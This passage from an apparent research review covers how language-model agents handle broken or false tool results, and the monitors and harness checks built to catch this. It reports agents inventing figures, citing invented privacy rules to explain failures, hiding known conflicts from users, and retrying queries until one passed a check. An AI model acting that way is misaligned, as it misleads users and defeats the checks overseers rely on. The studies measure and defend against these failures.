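1. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows that the tools returned. A different result leads to a rejection.
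2. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there. A total that passed the recalculation is exempt, because a correct total need not appear in any output.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. In the remaining cases, a language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

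After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception. Its fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

This design works well against invented values. Suppose an agent cannot open the sales table but reports revenue of $45,000. The code rejects that number because it appears in no tool output and no rows add up to it. The $32,000 total, however, passes every check, because the rows the agent received do add up to it and the answer addresses the right question. The supervising model never started because no error appeared during the run.

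When the data was partial, the full monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code checks alone did not lower it (40.7%). The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

A monitor needs the expected row count to catch the truncated total. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that many tools return a first page without indicating what was left out, and that a stronger model cannot supply this missing information. The paper recommends that tools record whether a result is complete, but that would help only if the record is correct. In the archive that reported 20 documents, a monitor that compared the 20 results with the reported count would have found a match.

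### Replies with no usable value

The agents in the truncation tests had some real data and usually another way to get the rest, but Sethi and colleagues tested agents that had neither. They wrote 1,024 test items about fictional internal systems, such as a bank's accounts or a company's stock. Each item asked for one exact value that the agent could get only from a tool. The researchers forced the agent to call the tool and returned the same unusable payload every time, so the only correct response was to report the failure.

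For example, an agent asked for an account balance might receive a success status and the string "#Zx!!". The researchers sorted the responses into four classes:

- An honest report withholds the balance and gives the true reason, that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- An unfaithful refusal withholds the balance but gives a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", when the tool exists for that purpose.
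- A hedged answer passes the value on with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A fabrication gives a value without a warning. It may be an invented one, such as $4,182.30, or the string "#Zx!!" itself.

The dishonest rate is the share of responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. "Dishonest" does not imply intent here. The main analysis covers 688 items, 86 for each type of failure, and excludes another 336 in which the user wanted something outside the tool's stated purpose. The table shows the dishonest rate under three standing prompts: a neutral prompt, one with an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returned, and the one that comes with smolagents, a software package for building agents.

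| Failure | Neutral | "Use the tool's value" | smolagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| Corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% | 24.4% |
| Outdated or expired value | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Requested field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% | 4.7% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Reply cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Server error, marked as an error | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
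| Timeout, marked as an error | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When agents were told to use the tool's value, the dishonest rate was 14.1% overall, 18.8% for the six silent failures and zero for the two loud ones. The rate for redacted values was 45.3%, but this includes agents that repeated "[REDACTED]" as the balance, which a user would notice immediately, as well as agents that made up a number. Only one of 5,111 responses hedged.

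All the figures in the table come from gemini-2.5-flash, a small model from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often current models fabricate. A larger model from the same family assigned the labels. In three other models, tested under fewer conditions, the instruction to use the tool's value increased fabrication by 6 to 17 points.

Developers usually build agents with frameworks, which are packages that supply the agent's loop and often a standing prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none contained instructions for handling a tool error or a result the model cannot use. They tested three of these prompts. The dishonesty rate was 24.7% with CrewAI's, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents'. The first two figures come from a simplified procedure, so they are not directly comparable with the third. CrewAI's prompt also contained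 the strongest instruction to give a final answer. Adding a short instruction to state first whether retrieval had succeeded reduced dishonesty under all three prompts.

### Why the studies disagree about truncation

Kaynar and colleagues found that truncation was by far the worst fault, but Sethi and colleagues found it among the mildest of the silent faults, at 3.5% to 10.5% depending on the prompt.

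The two studies removed different things from the tool results. An agent that receives only half of a table's rows can still add them up to a plausible total, but an agent that receives a reply about an account that stops just before the balance has no number to report and can see that it has none. Agents in the second study also did worse with redacted and corrupted values than with missing ones, because those values put something where the answer should be. In both studies, agents went wrong most often when the tool result contained something they could present as an answer.

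The studies also differ on failures that produce an error message. Agents tested on Sethi's items almost never answered dishonestly after one, while Kaynar's agents fabricated in 6% to 15% of such runs. Kaynar's agents had more chances to get something wrong, with up to 20 steps per run and other sources to try. Two of the four agents also ran on weak models.

### Empty results

An empty result is harder to judge because it can be correct. If a customer has made no purchases, a search for their purchases should return an empty list, but an empty list can also mean that the database failed to load.

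*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o, with 12 simulated business tools. Each tool returned a success status with an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code or a record with only an identifier. Singh classed 56.6% of the 396 valid responses as fabrication, a far higher rate than in the other two studies.

Much of the gap comes from how fabrication is defined. Under Singh's definition, an agent that read an empty list and reported "no transactions found" was fabricating, because it presented a failure as a verified fact. In Singh's examples, replying that no profile data is available for the user is fabrication, while replying that the agent was unable to retrieve the profile and that the data may not be available is honest. Under Sethi's definitions, an agent that withholds a balance because the query returned no rows is reporting honestly.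 Singh's stricter label is defensible when the tool really has failed, but the agent often has no way of knowing that.

Some harnesses label empty tool output before the agent sees it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes replacing it with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)" so that it never looks like a failure. This is sensible for a command that prints nothing when it works, but it would make a failure harder to notice when a lookup should have returned a record.

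Newer models may recognize an empty result and answer anyway. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the articles needed to answer certain general-knowledge questions from a search index. When the search tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 57% of the questions, up from 28% when the tool returned irrelevant passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 declined only 3% after the same message. They answered from memory and were right 39% of the time.

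Answering from memory can be helpful for questions like these if the agent tells the user where the answer came from, but the study did not measure whether agents did so. Memory cannot help with a private account balance, and agents could not use it for Sethi's fictional accounts, so results from one setting do not carry over to the other. Chandradevan and colleagues also compared an empty list with an explicit "no result" marker for two of the less capable agents, which declined about 79% of questions in each case.

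### Invented reasons for refusing

An agent can also admit that it has no answer but give a false reason. In one of Singh's tests, the user asked for a patient's allergy history and the medical-records tool failed silently. The agent replied that it could not access the records "due to privacy and security protocols". Neither its prompt nor the tool's description contained a rule against the request.

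A false reason like this may lead the user to look for someone with the right permissions instead of trying again. The operator sees what looks like a proper refusal while the tool stays broken.

Singh found one such refusal in 396 responses (0.25%) with a neutral prompt, and 15 in 380 (3.95%) when the prompt included a general instruction to prioritise privacy and not to share restricted or confidential information. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records, and the rest contracts, user profiles and staff records. None concerned balances, transactions or stock.

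The increase is statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain because the baseline is a single case. The agents had some reason to be cautious, since the added instruction mentioned confidential information, but they wrongly gave confidentiality as the reason for an unrelated failure.

In the main analysis by Sethi and colleagues, unfaithful refusals made up at most 1.74% of responses. Such refusals are easy to overcount, because the judging model sometimes labelled a true explanation as an invented excuse. This happened on the 336 items outside the tool's stated purpose, when agents correctly said that the tool could not supply the value. A person reviewed ten of those labels and rejected them all.

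## Search results, documents and calculations that are plausible but wrong

A tool result can be complete, readable and on the right topic, and still be false. A web search may list a former German chancellor as the current one, or a calculator may return a product that is 10% too high. An agent can detect such an error only if the result conflicts with the model's own knowledge or with a second source.

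### Corrupting three tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents pass on plausible but wrong tool results. They gave 14 models three tools and changed only the part of each result that mattered for the answer.

| Tool | Task | Plausible error | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor | "11" as the chancellor, or an invented name |
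| Sub-agent | Summaries of papers and novels, three per request | A false claim in place of a true one | A false claim added to the true ones |
| Code executor | 300 calculations with one operation each | A result up to 2 times too large or too small | A result 2 to 101 times too large or too small |

For web search, the agents wrote their own queries, and another model rewrote the results, up to five per search, to support one false answer and remove the true one. The sub-agent, a second language model that could read documents for the agent, returned a five-sentence summary, and the agent never saw the document. The code executor ran the agent's program correctly, but the researchers multiplied every number in its output by a fixed factor and, in half of the problems, also reversed the sign.

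Their main measure is the adoption rate:

*Adoption rate* = (final answers that use the false content) / (cases in which the false content reached the agent)

The override rate is the same fraction, but only for questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. It is the more informative of the two rates because search engines are meant to supply facts that a model lacks, and a model that doesn't know who won a recent election has little reason to reject a search result that names the wrong winner.

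| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Lowest and highest adoption | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 41.1% to 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 22.5% to 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% | 33.5% |

These figures are averages over the 14 models for plausible errors. The four OpenAI models in the sample solved 85% to 94% of the calculations by themselves, but when the executor returned a wrong number, they adopted it in 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

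Agents adopted fewer wrong results when they could spot the error from the question alone. They adopted an answer of the wrong kind, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6% of cases. They adopted invented names and extreme values in 36.9% of cases, perhaps because an invented politician still fits the question and agents need to know German politics to rule him out. In the calculations, agents adopted 56.3% of plausible errors that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it.

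Adoption was also lower for facts that never change (59.7%) than for fast-changing ones (76.6%), as it should be, but the override rate was 54% to 56% whether or not the fact could have changed. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but when given the altered search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey whose earlier flight never reached orbit.

The design may somewhat overstate how credulous the agents are in ordinary use. All the search results agreed on the false answer, whereas real searches seldom exclude the truth entirely. For the calculations, the prompt told the agent to use the tool, so in some cases the agent may have accepted a wrong result because it was following instructions. Six of the models adopted a wrong number in 40.2% of cases when the executor returned it, but in only 1.8% when the user stated the same number in the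 question. However, the agent had a tool only when the executor returned the number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool's authority. For search results, it made almost no difference whether the text came from the tool or the user.

### Stronger models and combined tools

The researchers repeated the search test on 90 of the questions with four stronger models, all of which now have successors.

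| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The sample is too small to rank the four models. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%, and whether a model "knew" the answer was judged from a single attempt without the tool. Still, all four adopted the false answer about half the time, less often than most of the 14 models in the main test.

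Another extension required two tools in sequence. The agent had to find a literary fact, look up the matching value in a table supplied with the problem, and use that value in a calculation. Six models tried 54 of these problems. When the tools returned correct results, accuracy was 98% to 99%. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 19.8% for search with the code executor and 26.2% for the sub-agent with the code executor. The override rate was around one half or higher at each step, so an agent that rejected the false fact could still accept the false calculation.

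The highest rates came from multiple-choice questions about long documents, where the agent read only a sub-agent's report. Agents adopted the false answer in 94.7% of cases, with an override rate of 91.9%. The override rate probably overstates how much knowledge the reports displaced. Each question had four options, and models got 40.3% right without the document, so some of the answers they "knew" must have been lucky guesses.

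### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents rarely warned the user when they adopted a false search result or calculation. Yang and colleagues found a warning in 4.2% of 25,659 such answers. Two thirds of the warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

But the agents had often noticed a problem. For two of the Qwen models, the researchers could read the agent's complete reasoning before its final answer. They looked only at runs in which the agent adopted the plausible error.

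| Model and tool | Runs | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning contains the correct answer | Final answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, code | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

The smaller model got 355 calculations wrong, and in 259 of them the correct number appeared in its last stretch of reasoning. It still gave the user the executor's number every time, without a warning. The required format cannot explain the missing warning, because it fixed only the last line of the response, and the model could have added one above that line.

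The shares that mention a conflict are probably a little high, because the language model that assigned the labels counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts. In a sample of search traces, people agreed with 84% of the conflicts it found. A trace can also contain the correct answer without the agent endorsing it. The table excludes runs in which the agent doubted the result and rejected it, so it doesn't show how often doubt leads to a better answer. For the GPT and Gemini models, only summaries of the reasoning were available, and these were often missing, so their figures are much less reliable.

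Many agents also made more tool calls after a corrupted result, especially with the code executor. Running the same program again could not help, because the executor applied the same factor each time, and the repeated number may have looked like confirmation. A calculation with a known answer, such as 2 + 2, would have exposed the fault. None of the prompts, reliability labels or training methods that the researchers tried removed the problem.

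### When a tool is worse than no tool

An adoption rate does not show whether the agent would have done better without the tool. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, define the value of a single call as

*V* = P(correct final answer | the agent makes the call) − P(correct final answer | the agent skips the call)

If *V* is negative, the call does more harm than good. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for whole runs in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They kept the model, prompt and step limit fixed and varied only whether the tool returned correct evidence, no evidence or wrong evidence. HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages, FEVER contains claims to verify, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. HotpotQA is scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer, and the other two are scored by percentage correct.

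| Task | Model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K with calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.5 points higher with a working search tool than with no tool, and 17.6 points lower with a broken one. All the models in the study are old, but the comparison with no tool is useful because a test with only correct and corrupted results cannot show that a tool has become worse than having none.

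However, the near-zero scores don't measure how often agents accepted the wrong evidence. For HotpotQA, that evidence was mostly true, since it consisted of genuine paragraphs from other pages. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so many of its runs probably ended in a fruitless search rather than a false answer. The calculator test is closer to a plausible error because it shifted whole-number results by about 10%, and using the faulty tool was again worse than having no tool.

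A single wrong result did much less damage. When only the first search went wrong, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, well above its score with no evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to filter out wrong results by obtaining two results for every search and discarding them if they differed too much. With 70% of results corrupted, the filter let no wrong ones through, but the success rate rose by only 5.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and fell by 4.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. When results are discarded, the agent has to rely on its own knowledge, so filtering raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 27 percentage points on the 73 questions it could answer from memory but made no measurable difference on the other 227. This kind of filter also works only if errors vary between calls, and would accept a wrong answer from a calculator that repeats the same mistake.

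Tool errors can also do harm when nobody planted them. Liu and colleagues studied an agent that answers questions about images with tools such as text recognition and object detection. They asked it for its best answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The call changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. In a sample of calls where the tool was wrong and the agent had been right, the agent switched to a wrong answer 13.9% of the time. The 13.9% figure is rough because two automatic labelling runs often disagreed about which tool outputs were wrong.

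### False documents

Corrupted documents cause similar problems outside an agent loop. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. A search step copied up to five short articles into the prompt, and the model answered once. Each question had a correct article and 12 altered versions. Some altered versions confidently stated a wrong answer, while others contained a numerical typo or replaced the content with filler on the same topic. Testing each question under 15 conditions produced 52,500 answers. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. Those for false answers and filler are averaged over three degrees of alteration.

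| Model | No articles | Correct articles | Articles with a false answer | Articles with filler | All versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

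The models score almost the same when the articles are correct, but differ by up to 47 points when the articles are false. Qwen3-32B could answer more of the questions correctly on its own than Claude Opus 4.6, but it dropped far more of its correct answers when an article contradicted them. A model that can answer a question correctly may therefore still adopt a false answer from an article, which is consistent with the override rates for agents.

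The study's own data undermine its further conclusion that irrelevant content is fairly harmless. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% of questions correctly without articles and 94.0% with "uninformative" ones. Truly uninformative articles could not have supplied the answers, so many of these must have contained them. This would also explain why the result seems to contradict the collapse on HotpotQA, where the off-topic paragraphs did lack the answer.

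The last column has a similar problem. About 79% of the passages in that condition were altered, but half of the altered versions had typos or filler, which could leave the correct answer in place. The models recovered partly because much of what they read was still correct.

### Ignoring a correct result

Models can also make the opposite error and trust their memory over what a tool or document says. RAGSTRESS cites a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that the models of the time relied too much on memory when a passage contradicted it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests newer models for this error with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to remember. For example, a share-price tool returns $247.83 when the training data suggest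 about $180, and the agent passes if it reports $247.83. The other 250 tasks need no tool.

Soni separates agents that never made the required tool call from those that made it and then ignored the result. Among 19 models, Grok-4.3 did best, handling 86.3% of the tool tasks correctly. It skipped the call in 11.8% and ignored the result in 1.7%. Seventeen models ignored the result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks, while two old Llama models did so in 11.2% and 30.4%. Nearly every model skipped the call much more often than it ignored the result, so agents that relied on memory usually hadn't called the tool at all.

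The rates are low partly because of the instructions. The prompt for the finance tasks states that "the tool return is ground truth" and that the model's training data are out of date. The agent may flag an odd value, but only after reporting it.

This scoring conflicts with the scoring for overreliance. In both tests, the model remembers one answer and the tool returns another. Soni counts keeping the remembered answer as a failure, while Yang and colleagues count abandoning it as a failure. An agent that always copied its tools would never fail Soni's test by ignoring a result, but it would have an adoption rate of 100% on Yang and colleagues' test. Both tests included three of the same models.

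| Model | Adopted a plausible false search result (Yang and colleagues) | Ignored a correct result (Soni) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.4% | 4.3% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the tasks and prompts differ, but all three models clearly lean towards accepting tool results. That may be reasonable if false results are rare. Suppose an agent adopts 60% of false results and ignores 3% of correct ones. If 1% of its tool results are false (an invented figure), then in 10,000 calls it will adopt 60 false results and ignore 297 correct ones. Adopting false results becomes the more frequent error only when more than about 5% of results are false.

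### Which source to follow

A simple calculation shows when an agent should prefer the tool. Let *r* be the probability that the tool's answer is right and *m* the probability that the model's own answer is right. Suppose that their errors are independent and that the two answers disagree. Then at most one of them is right, and the cases to compare are:

- The tool is right and the model is wrong, with probability *r*(1 − *m*).
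- The model is right and the tool is wrong, with probability *m*(1 − *r*).

The tool is the better choice if *r*(1 − *m*) > *m*(1 − *r*). The *rm* terms cancel, leaving *r* > *m*, so the agent should follow whichever source is more reliable for this question.

For a share price, *m* is close to zero because prices change daily, so even a mediocre tool is more likely to be right than the model. For Laika, a model might be right with probability 0.999 and a search result with probability 0.95 (these figures are also invented). If they disagree, the model is about 50 times as likely to be right. Soni's share-price example and the overreliance test's unchanging facts therefore call for different behaviour, and an agent could in principle do well on both.

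The calculations are a harder case than the override rate suggests. A Python program almost never gets a multiplication wrong, while GPT-5.4-nano got 6% of the problems wrong on its own. If the program disagrees with the agent's own answer and the agent knows nothing else, it should follow the program. To override it, the agent needs evidence against this result, such as a negative product of two positive numbers, a rough estimate that differs by a factor of two, or a wrong answer to 2 + 2. Any of these should lower *r* sharply. This makes the Qwen traces more troubling than the override rate alone, because the agents had often found a conflict and still reported the number as if nothing were wrong.

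Neither test gives the agent much information about *r*. Every relevant result is false in the corrupted runs of the first test, and every result counts as true in the second, so a habit of distrusting results helps in the first and fails in the second, while a habit of trusting them does the opposite. To judge a result on its merits, an agent would need to know how often the tool has been wrong before, when its data were last updated and whether a second source draws on the same data, because five search results that copy one another are little more evidence than one.

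When the agent has none of this, it can still report the disagreement. An answer that gives the tool's number and adds that the agent's own calculation differs would satisfy Soni's finance prompt. In the overreliance test, the researchers would still count that answer as adoption, but they would record the warning separately. The user would also know which number to check.

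## Errors that cannot be seen in the tool's reply

If a tool gives an agent the wrong name for the German chancellor, the agent can check it against what it learned in training. It can't check the number of tumour samples in a catalogue this way, because only the catalogue has that figure. If the catalogue ignores a condition in the query and counts every sample, nothing in the agent's prompt contradicts the result.

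### Ignored filters in real services

To find out how often this happens, Dip and colleagues sent each of 15 public research APIs one query without a filter, one with the documented filter, and two or three with a wrong but plausible filter name. Ten APIs answered at least one of the misnamed queries with HTTP 200, no warning, and the same count as the unfiltered query. The table shows four of them.

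| Service | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI Gene (genes) | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

An expert might doubt the ChEMBL figure, but nothing about 18,185 wildlife sightings looks wrong.

The other five APIs rejected the misnamed filter with an error. The same probe found two more faults. Six of the 14 APIs the researchers could test returned fewer records per page than requested without reporting an error, and three dropped a correctly named filter when its value contained a typo, such as an impossible date. Counting all three faults, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently at least once. These failures all followed a mistake in the request, so they don't mean that most replies from these services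 are wrong. On nine of the APIs, unguarded agents with correct documentation got 92.1% of counts right.

Some services ignore unknown filters on purpose. HL7, the organisation behind a standard for searching health records, generally advises servers to ignore parameters they do not recognise, partly because software between the client and the server may add its own. To compensate, the standard requires servers to list in each reply the parameters they actually used, and it lets clients ask for strict handling, where an unknown parameter causes an error. A harness could compare that list with the request and catch an ignored filter without further queries.

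In *SilentProbe*, Li and colleagues looked for a way to predict which mistakes a service will let through. A service's published description may list a field's permitted values in a form that a program can check, or only mention them in prose. The researchers sent slightly altered values, such as "usa" for "us", to services from 27 vendors. Excluding cases where the service interpreted the altered value correctly, 44 of 61 calls failed silently when the permitted values were given only in prose, and none of 111 did when a program could check them.

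This result shows that a checkable list allows some program to reject a mistake before the service can ignore it. It does not show that vendors with careful descriptions run more reliable services, because in 110 of the 111 cases the error came from a validator at Monid, an intermediary with which the researchers are affiliated, and the request never reached the vendor. The sample was also limited to cheap, read-only services available through Monid. Checkable lists are uncommon. Among 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions, only 15.2% had any limit that a program could check.

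### What agents told users after an empty reply

Li and colleagues also gave 12 models a people-search tool with a "department" field. The field accepted 18 terms, but its description mentioned only one, "executive", as an example. In all 88 scorable attempts, the models sent a term outside those 18 and the search failed silently. When the researchers added the accepted terms to the tool's description as a checkable list, failures fell to 0 of 89.

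In another test, the agents could see the tool's reply and call the tool again before answering questions such as how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. In 94 of 192 runs, the tool's last reply contained zero rows. The agents hedged most of their answers in those runs. For example, one Anthropic model reported 0 results but added that the database might be incomplete or that the department filter might need a different value.

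Still, the agents told the user that there were no such people in 41% of the 94 runs, and in 28% they did so without hedging. A Google model answered, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12% of runs the agent invented a figure, such as about 120,000 people in human resources. These errors should have been easier to catch than an inflated count, because American companies obviously employ engineers. A zero for a rare job in a small town would have been much more plausible.

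The agent retried with a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of the retries found the right one. Li and colleagues count a retry as detection, which gives a rate of 12%. This understates how often agents notice, because an agent that warns the user about its filter has noticed something even if it does not retry.

The retries failed because the agents searched for synonyms. One agent, asked about information security staff, tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity" and got zero rows each time, because the service filed these people under "it". Another agent, looking for engineers, got an empty result, dropped the department filter and received 42,619,384 rows. Reporting that number as the count of engineers would have produced the same error as an ignored filter.

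### The count check

The count check generalises the earlier revenue example, in which the European and non-European figures had to add up to the worldwide total. Let *N*(*A*) be the number of records that meet condition *A*. Every record that meets *A* either meets a second condition *B* or does not, so

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose a catalogue holds 150 human samples, 60 of them female, and an agent asks how many samples are human and female.

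| Query | Filter works | Sex filter ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Human and female | 60 | 150 |
| Human and not female | 90 | 150 |
| Sum of the two | 150 | 300 |
| Human | 150 | 150 |

When the filter works, 60 + 90 equals 150. When the filter is ignored, the sum is 300, so at least one of the replies must be wrong. For a query with several conditions, the harness repeats the test for each condition, which takes two extra queries each time. The failed check does not give the right answer, though, because all three replies in the last column are 150 and 60 cannot be calculated from them.

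The idea comes from software testing. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, split queries in a similar way and found 77 logic bugs, which make a database return wrong results without crashing. As Jaffray explains in a newsletter on databases, the usual version has three parts: the records that meet the condition, those that do not, and those with no value for it. Dip and colleagues use only two parts, so their check can reject a correct answer when values are missing. If 10 of the 150 samples had no recorded sex, for example, a correct database could return 60 and 80, which do not add up to 150. Their check held on all 25 live queries they tried, which is a small sample.

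Checking that the counts add up to the total does not catch errors that are consistent across queries. Suppose that, of 150 samples, 40 are labelled "kidney" and 15 "kidney tumour", and the service matches only the start of each label. It returns 55 for "kidney" and 95 for "not kidney", which still add up to 150.

The empty replies in the people search would probably pass too. If the service treats "engineering" as a label that nobody has, it returns 0 people with that label and 42,619,384 without it, and the two counts add up to the correct total. The sources disagree about whether this is a failure. Dip and colleagues count an empty result for an unknown value as correct because the service did apply the filter, and HL7 also tells servers to return an empty result for an unknown code. Li and colleagues count it as a silent failure because the user asked about engineers, not about a label.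 The second view is what matters to the user, but the service cannot determine what the user meant.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues built the count check into a system called SilentGuard, which runs in the harness. When a count fails the check, the harness sends the query once more. If the count fails again, the harness removes the number from the reply and notifies the agent that the result is unverified. It then accepts a count as the final answer only if that count has passed the check. After two rejections, the harness itself answers that the count cannot be determined.

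The researchers tested seven open-weight models, including Llama 4 and gpt-oss-120b, on 36 tasks. Each task asked how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only the count, so the agent could not inspect the records. The researchers injected six faults, such as dropping the last condition, joining conditions with OR instead of AND, or adding one to the count. Each fault recurred on every call. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of runs with a fault.

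| Setup | Wrong count | Correct count | No count | Correct with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Warning after a failed check | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Harness withholds the value | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

The 74.0% understates how often agents accepted a wrong count. One of the six faults affected only queries with "not". The check uses such queries, but the tasks seldom needed them, so agents usually received the right count despite that fault. With the other five faults, they gave a wrong count in about 88% of runs.

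The experiments separate three things that a guard can supply. The first is evidence that a count is wrong. The experiments isolate its effect by having a second model judge each result with and without the output of a count check. Without that output, the judge did not help. Agents gave wrong counts in 71.7% of runs when the judge only advised them and 70.8% when the harness blocked results the judge rejected. With the check's output, blocking reduced wrong counts to 6.1%, but advice still left them at 71.2%. The judge flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, and in 77.4% of these the agent reported the flagged count anyway.

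*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* uses "information absence" for cases where the system never recorded what the agent needs to judge a result, and "enforcement absence" for cases where the information exists but nothing makes the agent act on it.

The agents did react to warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. An answer like "150, but this count failed a consistency check" counts as wrong in the table, although it is much more useful than a bare 150. The small drop from 74.0% to 70.1% therefore understates how useful warnings are to a person who reads the whole answer.

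Permission to abstain made the largest difference among the measures that left the decision to the agent. The short addition to the prompt did more than permit abstention, since it also warned the agent that tools can return wrong data and instructed it to "say the count cannot be determined instead of reporting a number" if it could not confirm the result. After a warning from the check, the addition reduced wrong counts from 70.1% to 18.2%, with a range across models from 0% to 59%. Without the check, 73.3% of counts were wrong even with the addition, so permission alone does not help an agent that has no reason to doubt its result.

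When the harness enforced the check, most of this variation disappeared, and no model gave a wrong count in more than 3.7% of runs. This was partly because the harness hid the failed count from the agent. When it accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed one visible, agents gave wrong answers in 8.8% of runs, and the worst model did so in 24.8%. In about half of these cases, the agent had tried different queries until one passed the check, then reported its result even though that query answered the wrong question.

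Chandradevan and colleagues found a similar difference between warning and withholding when articles were missing from a search index. When a message replaced the irrelevant passages, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models declined 83.7% of questions, up from 24.4%. Leaving the passages visible below a warning raised the share by less than 5 percentage points for Haiku and the smaller Qwen3 model. The newer Claude models still answered from memory when the passages were withheld. SilentGuard would have stopped them because it checks the final answer as well as the tool's reply.

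### Results for three GPT-5.6 models

Dip and colleagues later repeated the main tests with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The table shows the percentage of faulted runs with a wrong count.

| Setup | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warning | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| The model runs the check itself | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
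| Harness withholds the value | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Sol was the most accurate of the three when nothing was broken (98.6%) but gave the most wrong counts when something was, because an agent that reliably completes the task will also reliably report a false count. Sol also responded best to a simple warning, which reduced its wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%. The same warning did little for Terra and nothing for Luna.

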